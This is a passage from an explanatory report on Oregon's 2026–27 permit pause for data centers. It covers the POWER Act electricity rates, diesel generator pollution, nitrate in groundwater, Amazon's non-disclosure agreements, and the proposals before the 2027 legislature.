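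Lines and substations are harder to resell. A utility might use a transformer it has ordered for another customer, but a finished substation beside an empty site earns nothing until the data center opens, while the utility pays interest on the money it borrowed to build it. A high-voltage line that also serves towns and farms is less risky, since they may need it anyway.

Utilities in other states face similar uncertainty. The analytics firm Orennia estimated that 191 gigawatts of planned data center capacity, concentrated in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, faced new risk after the November elections, according to *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026). Utility executives had shifted from promoting their data center projects to stressing their varied sources of growth, according to *2026 Q3 earnings roundup* (Lutz, 2026).

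### The POWER Act

The POWER Act (House Bill 3546) largely determines who pays for a delayed data center in PGE's and Pacific Power's territories. It applies to data centers that use or can use at least 20 megawatts. The PUC must put them in their own rate class and set their rates to match the cost of serving them. Each must also sign a contract of at least ten years with a minimum payment. In the Oregon Governor's Office's *POWER Act Press Conference Remarks*, Kotek said that a customer that needs major new power lines and substations should pay its fair share of the cost. The law also covers Idaho Power, which has no large data centers in Oregon.

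The PUC first applied the law to PGE, on 7 May 2026. Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Order No. 26-154* (2026) created a rate class called Schedule 96, with these main terms:

- **Minimum payments.** A data center pays for at least 90% of the generation and transmission capacity in its contract. If it contracts for 100 megawatts and uses 40, it pays for 90.
- **Local lines and substations.** It pays a flat charge that covers the full cost of expanding the distribution system to serve it.
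- **Penalties and exit fees.** It pays extra if it exceeds its contracted capacity or leaves early.
- **A queue.** It cannot connect until PGE has enough emissions-free power to serve it without falling behind on the state's clean energy targets.
- **A surcharge.** A site with 100 megawatts or more of capacity pays an extra cent per kilowatt-hour, which funds energy efficiency, home repairs and other help for the customers who struggle most with their bills. A site that drew 100 megawatts all year would pay about $8.8 million.

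Amazon, the Data Center Coalition and CUB signed a partial settlement on the framework for the new class. Verrus, the startup behind the $5 billion data center proposed in Salem, wanted another category for data centers that could cut their demand when the grid was under strain. To qualify, a site would have to be able to cut 20 megawatts or a quarter of its peak load, whichever was greater. PGE replied that it did not have enough information yet and proposed studying the idea in its next general rate case.

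PGE had hoped to charge the new rates from 10 June, but PUC staff asked for more time to check them. CUB, which had argued that PGE's proposal would still overcharge households, supported the delay. CUB spokesperson Charlotte Shuff said the PUC should "get this right the first time," according to OPB's *Oregon utility regulators delay PGE's data center rate increase for a month* (2026).

The commissioners unanimously approved PGE's rates on 7 July. Data centers' rates rose by 29.7% and households' fell by 1.3%, or about $1.91 a month on a typical bill, according to Samayoa's *Oregon approves PGE's 29.7% rate hike for data centers under landmark law* (2026). A PGE spokesperson said in May that the order would affect 16 data centers, according to OPB's *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity* (2026). Moser and Stevens told Kotek's Data Center Advisory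 Committee in *POWER Act Implementation* that PGE's June filing also included cuts of 3.7% for small businesses, 2.2% for other commercial customers and 1.5% for industrial ones.

On 16 November, five weeks into the permit pause, the PUC approved an agreement among Pacific Power, PUC staff, CUB and others, according to the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Oregon PUC Approves Avion Water Rate Agreement* (2026), a page that collects its news releases. Pacific Power will sign a separate agreement with each large data center and charge it directly for the cost of serving it. The PUC thought this suited the company's rural, scattered territory better than a shared rate. The largest sites will pay the same one-cent surcharge as PGE's.

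#### Who pays if a data center is late

Under PGE's terms, a company that signs a contract and then uses less power than planned still pays most of the cost. If it withdraws entirely, it owes an exit fee. There is less protection if a project in PGE's forecast never reaches a contract. PGE would have to find another use for anything it had bought or built, or ask the PUC to let it recover the cost from other customers.

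If a contract sets a fixed start date for minimum payments, the company may have to pay while it waits for DEQ. If payments begin only when the site connects, PGE must also wait for the money. It is unclear which terms apply to any project now on hold, or whether a company could argue that the state's pause excused it from paying.

In the Lower Umatilla Basin and The Dalles, who would pay for a canceled project depends on contracts and policies set by the local utilities. Amazon's Courtney Lee told legislators in September that the company paid for electrical improvements to protect other customers from rate increases, Sierra reported. If such payments did not cover the cost of a canceled project, a cooperative's other customers would probably have to make up the difference, because a cooperative has no outside shareholders.

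### Does the pause protect household bills?

There is a good argument that the POWER Act already protects PGE's customers from data center costs. Kotek herself said in late summer that the law was "working as intended." The $1.91 monthly cut saves PGE's 858,000 residential customers a total of about $20 million a year. PUC chair Letha Tawney said the new structure was "enabling responsible data centers to pay their own way," which suggests a way to accommodate growth rather than stop it.

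The argument is much weaker in the Lower Umatilla Basin. The Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Oregon PUC Approves New Rate Structure to Protect Customers* describes the law as protecting households and small businesses "served by investor-owned utilities." Umatilla Electric is a cooperative, so its customers are not in that group, even though the permit pause has had its clearest effect in their area. Their rates may still be fair, but those rates depend on the cooperative's decisions.

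Even in PGE's territory, the POWER Act governs how the PUC divides costs among customers but does not limit the total. PGE has asked to collect another $178.8 million a year, an increase of about 4.8%. The PUC will decide in June 2027, and new rates would take effect by 4 July, just after the permit pause is due to end. The $1.91 cut implies a typical bill of about $147 a month. If households received the average increase, they would pay about $7 more a month, over three times the saving. PGE attributes its request to investments in the grid, aging equipment and operating costs, so data centers would not be responsible for all of it.

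Data centers can also raise costs indirectly, by competing for power and equipment. The grid was reaching capacity, especially in extreme weather, and siting and permitting problems had delayed some new energy projects for years, according to OPB's *Oregon Gov. Kotek to create statewide data center advisory committee* (2026). The PUC acknowledged these "less direct impacts" when it created the one-cent surcharge. But the surcharge funds programs for the customers most in need, so it does not compensate everyone whose bill goes up.

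These are good reasons to doubt that the POWER Act is enough, but they do not show that the permit pause will lower anyone's bill. Existing data centers will keep drawing power, and nine months of growth is small compared with what utilities already supply. Bills also reflect other costs, and wildfire is a primary driver of rate increases at both investor-owned and consumer-owned utilities, according to a reply to legislators' questions after a January hearing, published by the Oregon Legislature (2026).

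The pause could slightly raise other customers' bills by delaying data centers that would cover their own costs and help pay shared ones, such as the cost of existing transmission lines. But if serving a data center would require expensive new power that its rates would not fully cover, other customers benefit from the delay.

Kotek did not mention household bills in the passage of her October letter that reporters quoted, but her office had cited power costs a month earlier, when it announced the separate state-land order. It had also used the PUC's findings on the POWER Act to argue for a new law requiring data centers to produce more of their own renewable energy. If lawmakers pass such a law before July, it could affect household bills for much longer than the pause.

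## Environmental and community groups

Oregon Rural Action, the nonprofit that made Kotek's letter public, welcomed the permit pause but said Oregon still needed new laws on data centers. It and its allies had wanted a three-year stop. The best evidence for their concerns is about air pollution. In a region-wide blackout, Amazon's diesel generators in the Lower Umatilla Basin could emit about nine tons of nitrogen oxides an hour. The evidence on groundwater is less settled. Amazon has agreed to pay $20.5 million to end a lawsuit over nitrate in the basin's wells, but it denies responsibility. In November, Oregon Rural Action released records showing that nine local governments had signed non-disclosure agreements with the company.

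### Oregon Rural Action and the September rally

Oregon Rural Action campaigns on social and environmental issues in eastern Oregon. Kaleb Lay, its director of policy and research, told OPB on 13 October that data center development would stop until the legislature had a chance to act, "assuming it is implemented the way we think it will be." His caution was reasonable, since DEQ has continued to work on draft permits.

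Lay hoped lawmakers would use the time to regulate data centers' water and electricity use and the secrecy around them. Lay said pausing permits was not enough because "we need new laws to protect all of Oregon." If lawmakers pass nothing by July, DEQ will go back to judging applications by the standards that Oregon Rural Action considers too weak.

The group had helped organize a rally outside the Capitol on 8 September, along with Food & Water Watch and Columbia Riverkeeper. About 100 people from environmental, public health, farm and social advocacy groups attended, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Kotek Pauses Data Centers on State Land* (2026). They wanted a three-year pause on new data center development, which Democratic lawmakers had proposed in a bill.

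Kotek joined them and said she supported a moratorium until data center development was "done on our terms." But she did not endorse a three-year moratorium, and the state-land order she announced that day did not cover private land. The developers of a $5 billion data center in Salem had already submitted plans for a privately owned site after Kotek canceled the sale of state land to them. They submitted those plans just before the city council met to consider a local moratorium.

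The permit pause a month later also covers private land, which brings it much closer to what the coalition wanted, but it is only about a quarter as long.

Food & Water Watch and Columbia Riverkeeper do not appear to have responded publicly to the permit pause, though both support the longer stop. Columbia Riverkeeper, which works to protect the river and its salmon, has focused on documenting the industry's growth. In February, it published a county-by-county report on data centers along the Columbia in Oregon and Washington (Columbia Riverkeeper, 2026). On 4 November, McNealy (2026) announced another of the group's reports, on data centers' effects on the river's water, in *What are data centers’ impacts on water?* WaterWatch's *How Oregon’s Data Center Boom is Supercharging a Water Crisis*, a feature on Amazon's growth in Morrow County, also links the industry to the area's water problems.

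### Diesel generators in a blackout

Oregon's regulators have not modeled how much pollution a cluster of data centers would release if all of them lost power at once. OPB reporter April Ehrlich therefore estimated this for the Lower Umatilla Basin, where Amazon has 14 large data centers within about 30 miles. Their generators have a combined capacity of about 3,700 megawatts, more than 200 times that of the backup generators at Oregon's public academic hospital system.

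OPB explained the method:

1. Ehrlich used DEQ permits to list every generator at the 14 sites and its capacity.
2. She removed the generators with modern pollution controls, which four of the sites have in part.
3. She calculated how much the remaining generators could emit.
4. The Uptime Institute, a consultancy for data center operators, and the Better Data Center Project, which campaigns for cleaner ones, worked out how much power the sites would need in a blackout and how many generators would run.

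The low estimate was about nine tons of nitrogen oxides an hour. That is as much as 38,000 semi-trucks emit in an hour of driving, or about twice what all the vehicles on Oregon's roads emit in that time. Nitrogen oxides contribute to smog. The generators would also release soot, whose fine particles can enter the bloodstream and raise the risk of heart attacks and lung disease.

Amazon told Ehrlich that an early version of the calculation was far too high, and she found an error in it. The company did not challenge the final version. It mainly objects that the scenario is very unlikely, because the Umatilla Electric Cooperative's whole territory would have to lose power at once. Amazon spokesperson Adrienne Talbot said this had "never happened in the utility's 89 years of operation," Ehrlich reported.

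Two weeks after Talbot's statement, a wildfire cut power across the entire territory of a neighboring utility, the Oregon Trail Electric Cooperative, for about an hour. The outage shows that the scenario is possible in Umatilla, though not that it is likely. The risk may also be growing. The Western Electricity Coordinating Council, which monitors the reliability of the western grid, projects more than 700 hours of potential power failures a year in the Pacific Northwest by 2034. This projection covers the whole region, so it does not mean the basin would lose power for that long.

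A blackout of a few hours could expose nearby towns to a lot of exhaust without bringing any site close to its yearly limit of 100 tons. Spread evenly over the 14 sites, nine tons an hour is about 0.64 tons per site. At that rate, an average site would take six and a half days to reach the limit.

DEQ's permits also limit each campus to around 700,000 gallons of diesel a year. Ali Mirzakhalili, the agency's air quality administrator, doubted that this would be enough for a long emergency. Mirzakhalili said that companies would use more if they needed it, "and we're not going to stop that."

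State regulators told Ehrlich that routine maintenance testing of generators does not release a concerning amount of pollution. Loyd described a typical schedule of half an hour every two weeks, which comes to 13 hours a year for each generator, close to Amazon's figure of 12. Mirzakhalili was concerned about many generators running together during a heat wave or a wildfire, when the cumulative effect would be "incredibly high."

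#### Running generators to relieve the grid

Many backup generators could also run at once without a blackout. When demand for electricity is very high, a utility may ask data centers to stop drawing from the grid, and most then switch to their generators. DEQ does not currently permit this use of generators at most Oregon data centers, according to Loyd.

The federal government can override environmental limits on data centers' use of backup power. During winter storms in 2026, the US Department of Energy let data centers in 14 states and the District of Columbia run on backup power regardless of those limits. Oregon's rules might therefore not stop data centers from doing the same during a regional power shortage.

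DEQ fined an Amazon data center in Hermiston for violating its air permit in its use of an emergency diesel generator, according to Tri-Cities Business News' *Data centers are driving demand for gas from Northwest utilities*.

The same article reported that emissions from Oregon's consumer-owned utilities have risen since 2019 because the utilities have bought more "unspecified" power, which is wholesale electricity whose source is not identified. DEQ found that most of the increase came from the Umatilla Electric Cooperative's purchases to supply Amazon. Amazon said a recent deal with the cooperative let the company choose the energy supply for its data centers.

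#### Cleaner generators

Pollution controls can cut a generator's emissions by about 90%, but neither federal nor state rules require them on emergency generators, because the engines run rarely. Ehrlich reported that California, Virginia, Illinois and Washington have strictly limited the use of generators without these controls at data centers, and that Washington is also modeling the pollution from large clusters of generators.

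Amazon told OPB that all of its new data centers would have generators with pollution controls, but it did not directly answer a question about replacing its old generators. The planned controls weaken the air pollution case for the permit pause, at least for Amazon, because the pause delays the cleaner equipment while the existing generators stay in place. If the controls work as expected, ten new campuses would emit about as much exhaust in a blackout as one older campus of the same size. That exhaust would still add to pollution in towns that already have more large generators nearby than anywhere else in the state.

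Replacing Amazon's existing generators would do far more to reduce the risk. A controlled generator can cost more than $1 million, nearly twice the price of a standard one. Amazon has 3,700 megawatts of generators in the basin, or roughly 1,450 generators at the statewide average of about 2.5 megawatts each. Replacing them all would cost about $1.5 billion, though the actual cost would be lower because some already have controls. For comparison, Amazon's profit last year was $78 billion.

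Local officials have mostly left the question to the state. Hermiston's assistant city manager, Mark Morgan, told Ehrlich that city staff were "not air quality experts" and relied on regulators to keep the air safe. But DEQ does not regulate emergency running at these sites, which is the risk that most concerns DEQ's air quality administrator. Morgan also said that the jobs and fees from data centers had outweighed the costs.

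### Nitrate and water use

Nitrate in drinking water is especially dangerous to infants, and the federal limit is 10 milligrams per liter. Many households in the Lower Umatilla Basin depend on private wells, and nitrate contamination there is an old problem. Its main sources include fertilizer, manure and wastewater from food processing. The dispute over data centers is whether their cooling water has made the contamination worse.

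Residents who sued Amazon in a class action alleged that its data centers had polluted groundwater in eastern Oregon. McNamara (2026), in *Amazon Will Pay $20.5 Million Over Claims Data Centers Polluted Eastern Oregon*, described how the residents said this happened. The data centers produce cooling wastewater that is high in nitrate. Some of it goes into open canals and some to the Port of Morrow, and it ends up on five farms in the area. Nitrate that the crops do not absorb can seep into the groundwater.

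A data center can produce high-nitrate wastewater without adding any nitrate. Many data centers cool their equipment by evaporating water, which leaves the nitrate behind in a smaller volume. If water arrives with 7 milligrams of nitrate per liter and three-quarters of it evaporates, the rest contains 28 milligrams per liter, nearly three times the limit for drinking water. The total amount of nitrate stays the same, so the harm depends on where the water came from and where it goes. Pumping water from one aquifer and spreading the wastewater on fields above another could raise nitrate levels in some wells.

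Amazon denied the allegations. A spokesperson said eastern Oregon had faced groundwater problems for decades, "long before we opened our data centers," according to Tri-Cities Business News' *Amazon to pay $20.5 million settlement over northeast Oregon nitrate pollution*. The company said it settled early to spend its time and money on the community instead of litigation.

The history supports Amazon's point that data centers did not start the problem, but it does not rule out that they added to it later. The plaintiffs also blame several other businesses, including the potato processor Lamb Weston, Threemile Canyon Farms, Beef Northwest and the utility Portland General Electric. The court has not decided whether the contamination claims against Amazon are true, and McNamara's account of the settlement gives no measurement of Amazon's share of the nitrate.

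The size of Amazon's settlement is a poor measure of its share of the pollution. Amazon's payment is about 40% of the $51.7 million in settlements that the plaintiffs' lawyers have reached in litigation over the basin's groundwater. But companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of a trial, and a rich defendant may pay more than its share.

The settlement money would pay for clean drinking water in the basin's groundwater management area, which covers 562 square miles and includes Boardman, Hermiston and Irrigon. Some would go to public projects, such as extending water pipes to homes that use private wells. The rest would help people deepen or alter their wells to reach cleaner water in the basalt below. Well owners would qualify with a recent test showing nitrate above 70% of the legal limit, or another contaminant above its limit. The settlement has preliminary approval, and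 the court will hold a hearing on its fairness on 12 January 2027.

The permit pause can limit new wastewater but does nothing about existing data centers' discharges or the nitrate already in the ground.

Public information about the data centers' water use is harder to find than information about their generators. Amazon contributed about $25 million toward water and other utility works in Hermiston so that the city could supply the company, which suggests a large demand but does not show how many gallons the data centers use. In its 2025 sustainability report, Amazon described its data centers as seven times more water-efficient than the industry average, but that comparison covers the whole company. A large data center can use a lot of water even if it is efficient, and residents of a dry farming region need to know the total.

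### The campaign for a hearing in Boardman

Before the permit pause, residents sent DEQ dozens of comments asking for an in-person hearing on the air permit for Amazon's proposed hyperscale data center near Boardman, and 700 people signed a petition. The Corvallis Advocate reported both figures, citing Oregon Rural Action. It is unclear how many signers live near the site.

A hearing would let residents question DEQ's staff about emissions from the new generators and put their objections on the record, but it would not let them block a permit.

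Kotek's letter gave the campaigners a delay but did not settle whether they would get a hearing. No hearing was known to have taken place by early December. If DEQ takes the permit up again in July 2027, residents may have to renew their request. They would also have a new argument for a hearing, since any laws passed in the meantime could change what DEQ has to consider.

Some of the opposition is about living beside data centers. Josh Walton's family built a house among farms outside Umatilla, and it now faces a four-building Amazon complex. Walton told Ehrlich that the complex's lights shone into the bedrooms at night and that its cooling fans sounded like low-flying jets on most summer days. An air or water permit would not address the light or the noise.

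Other residents have raised concerns with local officials. On 5 November, while Amazon and Morrow County were promoting data centers in Boardman, three people spoke at a planning commission meeting in Irrigon, 14 miles away. Barrett Dash, a farmer, questioned what the town of 2,000 had gained from the 11 data centers around it when it still had "no grocery store in 2026," OPB reported. Dash was mainly worried about water. Another resident, Gary David, spoke about air pollution, and both wanted county officials to be more open.

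Public comments may not fully reflect local support or opposition. During three days of interviews in Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla, Ehrlich met security guards, contractors and others with ties to Amazon, but none would speak on the record because they worried about offending one of the region's major employers. Some hoped for better jobs at Amazon, so their silence does not show that they opposed the company.

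### Non-disclosure agreements

On 17 November, Oregon Rural Action announced that it had identified, through public records requests, nine local governments in Morrow and Umatilla counties that had signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon. The nine included the city of Umatilla and Umatilla County, which had gone to court six days earlier to end the permit pause.

According to the group's press release, as OPB reported it, the agreements renew automatically every three years. If either side ends one, its restrictions stay in force for another five years, so the government would still have to keep Amazon's information confidential during that time.

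The group also released a 2017 email in which an Amazon representative told Byron Smith, Hermiston's city manager, that the company would not provide data about its wastewater unless the city signed a non-disclosure agreement. It is unclear whether Smith signed one.

The email is the most important part of the release because it concerns pollution. Companies often ask for secrecy while they choose a site so that landowners don't raise their prices and competitors don't learn their plans. Those reasons are much weaker for secrecy about wastewater. A city that takes a data center's wastewater into its sewers needs to know what the water contains, and so do residents who drink from nearby wells.

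Becky Davison, a Hermiston resident, said in the press release that the records proved the data center boom was "built on a foundation of secrecy." She wanted to know how much water the data centers used, how contaminated their wastewater was and where it went, and she accused Amazon of using the agreements to hide the answers.

The email supports that accusation for one request in 2017. It does not show that Amazon withheld wastewater data from all nine governments, or that the data would have revealed a problem. A non-disclosure agreement does not necessarily override public records law. Amazon's 2023 agreement with Pima County, Arizona, barred the county from revealing even that the two were in talks but allowed disclosures required by law, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026).

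Companies can also keep information private without such an agreement. Google asked DEQ to withhold the list of its generators in The Dalles as a trade secret, and the agency agreed. Amazon let DEQ publish the same information about its generators, so OPB could estimate emissions from Amazon's generators but not from Google's.

#### Amazon's change of policy

Amazon announced on 2 October, a week before Kotek's letter, that it would stop using non-disclosure agreements with government agencies on data center projects. WSOC TV's *Amazon ends data center NDAs with government agencies* (2026) reported that the company also promised a $1 billion community investment program tied to data center construction.

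The new policy may make little difference to the nine Oregon governments. Amazon did not say when it announced the policy whether it would release agencies from agreements they had already signed, Novaknown noted. Unless it releases them, the old restrictions could remain in force for years. Amazon did not respond to OPB's request for comment on Oregon Rural Action's findings before publication.

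It is also unclear how the nine governments have responded to the findings. Months earlier, a member of the public asked at a Morrow County planning commission meeting whether anyone present had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Planning director Tamra Mabbott replied that her staff had not, according to draft minutes in a June packet from Morrow County (2026). Her answer covered only the planning staff, so other county officials could have signed one.

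Two local governments in western Oregon have moved to prevent non-disclosure agreements for data centers. Eugene's city manager, Jenny Haruyama, signed an order on 16 September that bans city employees from signing them (Moore, 2026, *Eugene bans city employees from signing non-disclosure agreements for data centers*). In October, commissioners in surrounding Lane County told their staff what they wanted in a similar ordinance, which would also apply to other industrial buildings (Ziegler, 2026, *Lane County Commissioners consider NDA ban for data centers*). That wider scope would make it harder for a company to avoid the ban by not revealing that its project is a data center.

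## What the 2027 legislature is being asked to decide

The permit pause ends in July 2027, about six months after Oregon's legislature convenes, so its lasting effect depends largely on what lawmakers pass before then. Kotek told DEQ that the pause would make room for reforms that lawmakers might consider "with my support." On 2 December her Data Center Advisory Committee recommended halving property tax breaks for data centers, phasing out their diesel generators and banning non-disclosure agreements. A group of Democrats wants to stop new data centers for three years. Kotek, who appears to have won reelection in November, has promised her own bill but had not released details by the end of that month.

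### The committee's September paper

The committee was supposed to deliver a cost-benefit analysis by mid-September. Kotek changed the assignment shortly before that deadline, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026). On 10 September the committee instead released 20 pages of "preliminary learnings and questions," with few conclusions.

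A cost-benefit analysis would have weighed jobs and tax revenue against costs such as pollution, forgone taxes and demand on the grid. The committee had only some of the information needed for one. ECOnorthwest had estimated jobs and income, but Wirkkala and Ferreira told the committee on 31 July, in *Understanding Oregon's Data Center Industry* (2026), that all their results were preliminary and the technical documentation would come later. State regulators had not modeled the pollution from a regional blackout, so there was no official estimate of one of the main possible costs.

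The committee's original written assignment did not include tax policy. Kotek later asked the committee to address it, according to the State of Oregon's *DCAC Session 1 Facilitator Summary* (2026), notes on a February meeting. The committee recommendation that has since attracted the most attention is about taxes.

The public could comment on the September paper through an online form until 24 October. The committee also held more than nine hours of listening sessions, according to the State of Oregon's *Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee*. The state does not appear to have published a summary of the written comments. OPB reported that an earlier committee survey found widespread opposition to new data centers.

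### The final recommendations

The committee's final report would let companies keep building in Oregon, but under much stricter rules. Co-chair Margaret Hoffman said the state needed to "send a clear market signal" about the standards companies would have to meet, according to Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026). The committee also wants a new state office to monitor the industry.

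By late November more than a dozen legislators, mostly Democrats, had drafted or backed plans of their own, according to Focal News' *Oregon Lawmakers Drown Data Center Debate* (2026). Many of their ideas overlap with the committee's:

| Subject | Committee's recommendations | Lawmakers' proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Halve property tax breaks; give none for replacement computers | End local property tax breaks; tax equipment purchases, or energy and water use |
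| Electricity | Clean energy for new data centers, and for existing ones within four years; help paying for grid upgrades; lower demand at regional peaks | Clean energy; higher or wider fees for home efficiency and rooftop solar |
| Backup power | Phase out diesel generators | Batteries instead of diesel |
| Water | Monthly reports on use and discharge; long-term forecasts | Disclosure of water and power use |
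| Secrecy | Ban non-disclosure agreements; make developers name their parent company | End non-disclosure agreements for projects still in planning |

It is unclear whether all seven committee members supported every recommendation. One member is Dan Dorran of Umatilla County, which has gone to court over the permit pause.

### A three-year moratorium

Senators Jeff Golden and Courtney Neron Misslin and Representatives Lesly Muñoz and Farrah Chaichi, all Democrats, announced in August that they would propose a three-year moratorium. Two Democratic candidates, Tammy Carpenter and Myrna Muñoz, joined them. News From The States reported that the proposal is called the Responsible Data Center Development Act.

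The sponsors presented the proposal as a moratorium on large data centers, but Baumhardt's account of the announcement gives no size threshold and lists no exemptions. Either could change its effect considerably. New York's one-year moratorium, the only statewide one to have passed by August, covers data centers that use 20 megawatts or more. Oregon's POWER Act uses the same threshold for its electricity rates. A similar limit in the proposed moratorium would cover hyperscale sites but let companies build smaller data centers. An exemption for pending applications, like the one in Hillsboro's local moratorium, might allow Amazon's stalled project near Boardman to go ahead.

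A three-year pause would matter much more than a nine-month one. At DEQ's average permitting rate for data center backup generators in 2024 and 2025, a three-year pause would hold up about 2,100 megawatts of generator capacity, equal to a third of the total permitted by July 2026. A company might wait nine months for a site it liked, but it would have a much stronger reason to build elsewhere if it had to wait until 2030.

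The Oregon Working Families Party, the Democratic Socialists of America, several conservation groups and some farm owners support the moratorium. Columbia Riverkeeper also supports it and argues in *Take Action*, a letter for residents to send to their legislators, that Oregon needs time to assess the burden data centers impose. Amazon and the governments of Umatilla and Umatilla County will probably oppose it, since they object even to the shorter permit pause. Construction unions, which opposed Hillsboro's local moratorium, may object too.

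The committee's report weakens the argument for more time, because the committee has already spent most of a year studying data centers. But it did not deliver the cost-benefit analysis in September, and many of its recommendations would need detailed rules, which DEQ or another agency might take months to write after a bill passed. A shorter moratorium that ended when the rules were ready would allow time to write them without stopping construction for a fixed three years.

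Kotek supports a moratorium but has not endorsed that length. In August she still said that Oregon should have data center growth "over time," according to OPB's *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (2026).

### Tax breaks

Together with halving the tax breaks, the committee's separate proposal for replacement computers would cut them by much more than half. Suppose a data center has a full property tax exemption for ten years, its servers make up 70% of its taxable value, and the company replaces them all after five years.

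1. For the first five years, the company would pay half of its normal tax.
2. For the next five, it would pay full tax on the new servers and half on everything else, or 85% of its normal bill.
3. Over the ten years, it would pay an average of about 68%.

The exemption would therefore lose about two-thirds of its value. The loss would be smaller for a company that kept its servers longer.

The state's revenue estimates will also depend on whether the cut applies to exemptions that companies already have. Data centers saved more than $450 million in property tax last year. Halving those savings would raise about $225 million a year, but a law covering only new projects would raise little at first.

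Some lawmakers want to end the tax breaks altogether. In March, Golden tried to exclude data centers from all of Oregon's property tax incentives, which he described to Baumhardt as "a mild proposal that was treated as radical six months ago." The legislature instead passed a temporary pause on enterprise zone breaks. Focal News reported that Representative Lamar Wise, a Portland Democrat with another plan, wants to "tax the crap out of data centers."

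A new tax on equipment could cost companies a great deal, because Oregon has no sales tax and data centers buy billions of dollars' worth of servers. It would also be harder to pass, because the state constitution requires a three-fifths vote in each chamber for bills that raise revenue.

The strongest opposition to tax changes will probably come from the construction unions and the League of Oregon Cities, which defended the breaks as a source of jobs when lawmakers debated the March pause. Their argument works better against ending the breaks than against halving them, because half an exemption might still attract a company that had other reasons to come.

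### Electricity and backup power

Data centers use about a quarter of Oregon's electricity, according to Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy* (2026). A clean energy requirement would probably have the most effect in eastern Oregon, since PGE's new data center customers already have to wait for emissions-free power.

Kotek's bill could include a similar requirement, since her office has called for a law on renewable energy for data centers. The committee's proposal would give existing data centers four years to comply. Their owners could object that they signed power contracts under the old rules.

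The proposal on diesel generators goes much further than DEQ's current standards. Unlike the permit pause, it would also reduce the pollution from a regional blackout.

Replacing diesel generators with batteries would be a large technical change. A 100-megawatt site needs about 17 megawatt-hours of storage for the ten minutes that batteries now cover. To run for four hours on batteries alone, it would need 400 megawatt-hours, 24 times as much, and an outage could last longer. Lawmakers would have to decide how long a site must be able to run and whether it could keep some generators for emergencies.

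### Water, secrecy and land

Monthly water reports would address one of the main complaints in the Lower Umatilla Basin, where residents have had trouble finding out how much water data centers use and what is in their wastewater. The committee's proposal covers discharge as well as use. Data on use alone would not show whether a data center was adding to the area's nitrate problem.

Amazon may have little reason to fight a ban on non-disclosure agreements, since it said in October that it would stop using them with government agencies, and a state ban would bind its competitors too. The ban might not end all secrecy, because companies could still claim trade secrets, as Google did for its generators.

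The requirement to name a parent company would help residents at an earlier stage. Developers often work through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, as Amazon did in Walla Walla County, Washington.

The committee also proposed land-use rules that would bar data centers from high-value farmland, set up a review zone extending 1,500 feet from homes and schools, and require a plan for dismantling sites that companies stop using. Morrow and Umatilla counties may resist the first two as limits on local control. The farmland rule could affect Amazon's 1,300 acres near Boardman, which used to belong to a dairy operation, depending on how the state classifies the land.

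Amazon has long-standing relationships with officials who will have a say in these debates. Within a month of Kelly Doherty joining the Port of Morrow's commission in 2023, an Amazon representative wrote and offered to introduce two executives, Sheena Sharma and Courtney Lee. Sharma and Lee made the company's case to legislators in September 2026, according to OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026).

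### Voters and the November election

By October, both major candidates for governor, Kotek and Republican Senator Christine Drazan, supported a moratorium, and each accused the other of having done too little earlier. Drazan ran an advertisement accusing Kotek of "rolling out the red carpet" for data centers, Willamette Week reported. Kotek had backed a plan earlier in the year to expand enterprise zones but changed course after a backlash.

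In a survey that OPB commissioned from DHM Research, a Portland polling firm, nearly two-thirds of likely voters favored a temporary ban, and more than 70% opposed a data center near their home. The number of respondents and the exact wording of the question about a ban are unclear.

More is known about a separate DHM survey. DHM Research (2026) questioned 600 Oregon voters from 23 to 28 July, with a margin of error of four percentage points. One policy in its *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026) was to "place a temporary halt on new AI data center construction," which two-thirds of respondents supported, VanderHart (2026) reported. Respondents opposed tax breaks for AI data centers by 73% to 21%, even though the question mentioned "the construction and tech jobs they bring."

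The two surveys show broad support for a pause, but not for a particular length. The July question also covered only AI data centers, while DEQ's permit pause covers all new ones. A statewide sample of 600 also provides little information about opinion in the places with the most at stake. Morrow County has about 12,000 of Oregon's more than four million people, so a proportional sample would include about two of its residents.

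In late November, Kotek was preparing to introduce a data center bill in January and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 60 days. She appears to have won the election, given these plans, though she and Drazan were statistically tied in October.

The clearest election result on data centers came from Washington County, which includes Hillsboro. Candidates who promised to restrict the industry won a series of races there, according to *Fury over data centers drove progressives to flip Washington Co* (Brannan, 2026). The winners include Senator-elect Myrna Muñoz. Senator Janeen Sollman, a Hillsboro Democrat, had already lost her seat over the issue in the May primary.

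Sam Diaz, who directs 1000 Friends of Oregon, said the wins showed that the state was "hungry for a new direction for our economy." The wins are good evidence of anger in Washington County, where local governments had approved large tax breaks, but weaker evidence about the rest of Oregon. Brannan interviewed five of the winners, whose main goal at the state level is the three-year moratorium.

### When a new law could take effect

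If lawmakers met Kotek's 60-day goal, they would pass a bill by about late March. Some of them expect it to take much longer, Focal News reported.

Passing a moratorium bill before July may not be enough to keep permits on hold. Oregon's constitution delays new laws until 90 days after the session ends, unless lawmakers declare an emergency in the bill. If the session ended in late June, a moratorium without an emergency clause would begin in late September. DEQ could issue permits in the nearly three months between the end of the pause and the start of the moratorium.

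Tax laws cannot have an emergency clause, but timing is less of a problem for them because the current pause on enterprise zone tax breaks also lasts until 90 days after the session. New limits could begin when that pause ends.

### If no law passes by July

If the legislature passes nothing and Kotek does not extend the permit pause, DEQ can resume issuing permits in July under its existing rules. It would not have to approve every application, and companies would not all get decisions at once. Amazon's Boardman project, whose draft permit had already reached public comment, could be among the first to get a decision.

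The state-land order would also expire on 1 July, so agencies could again consider leasing or selling land for data centers. Enterprise zone tax breaks would return later, so a company that wanted them might wait until autumn to go ahead.

Kotek could try to prevent this by writing to DEQ again. In her October letter, she gave the coming legislative session as a reason for the pause, but that reason would no longer apply once the session ended. Umatilla and Umatilla County would have a stronger argument against a second pause, because DEQ would have delayed decisions longer and lawmakers would already have had a chance to act. If a judge had ruled for them by then, Kotek might need a new legal basis for any extension.
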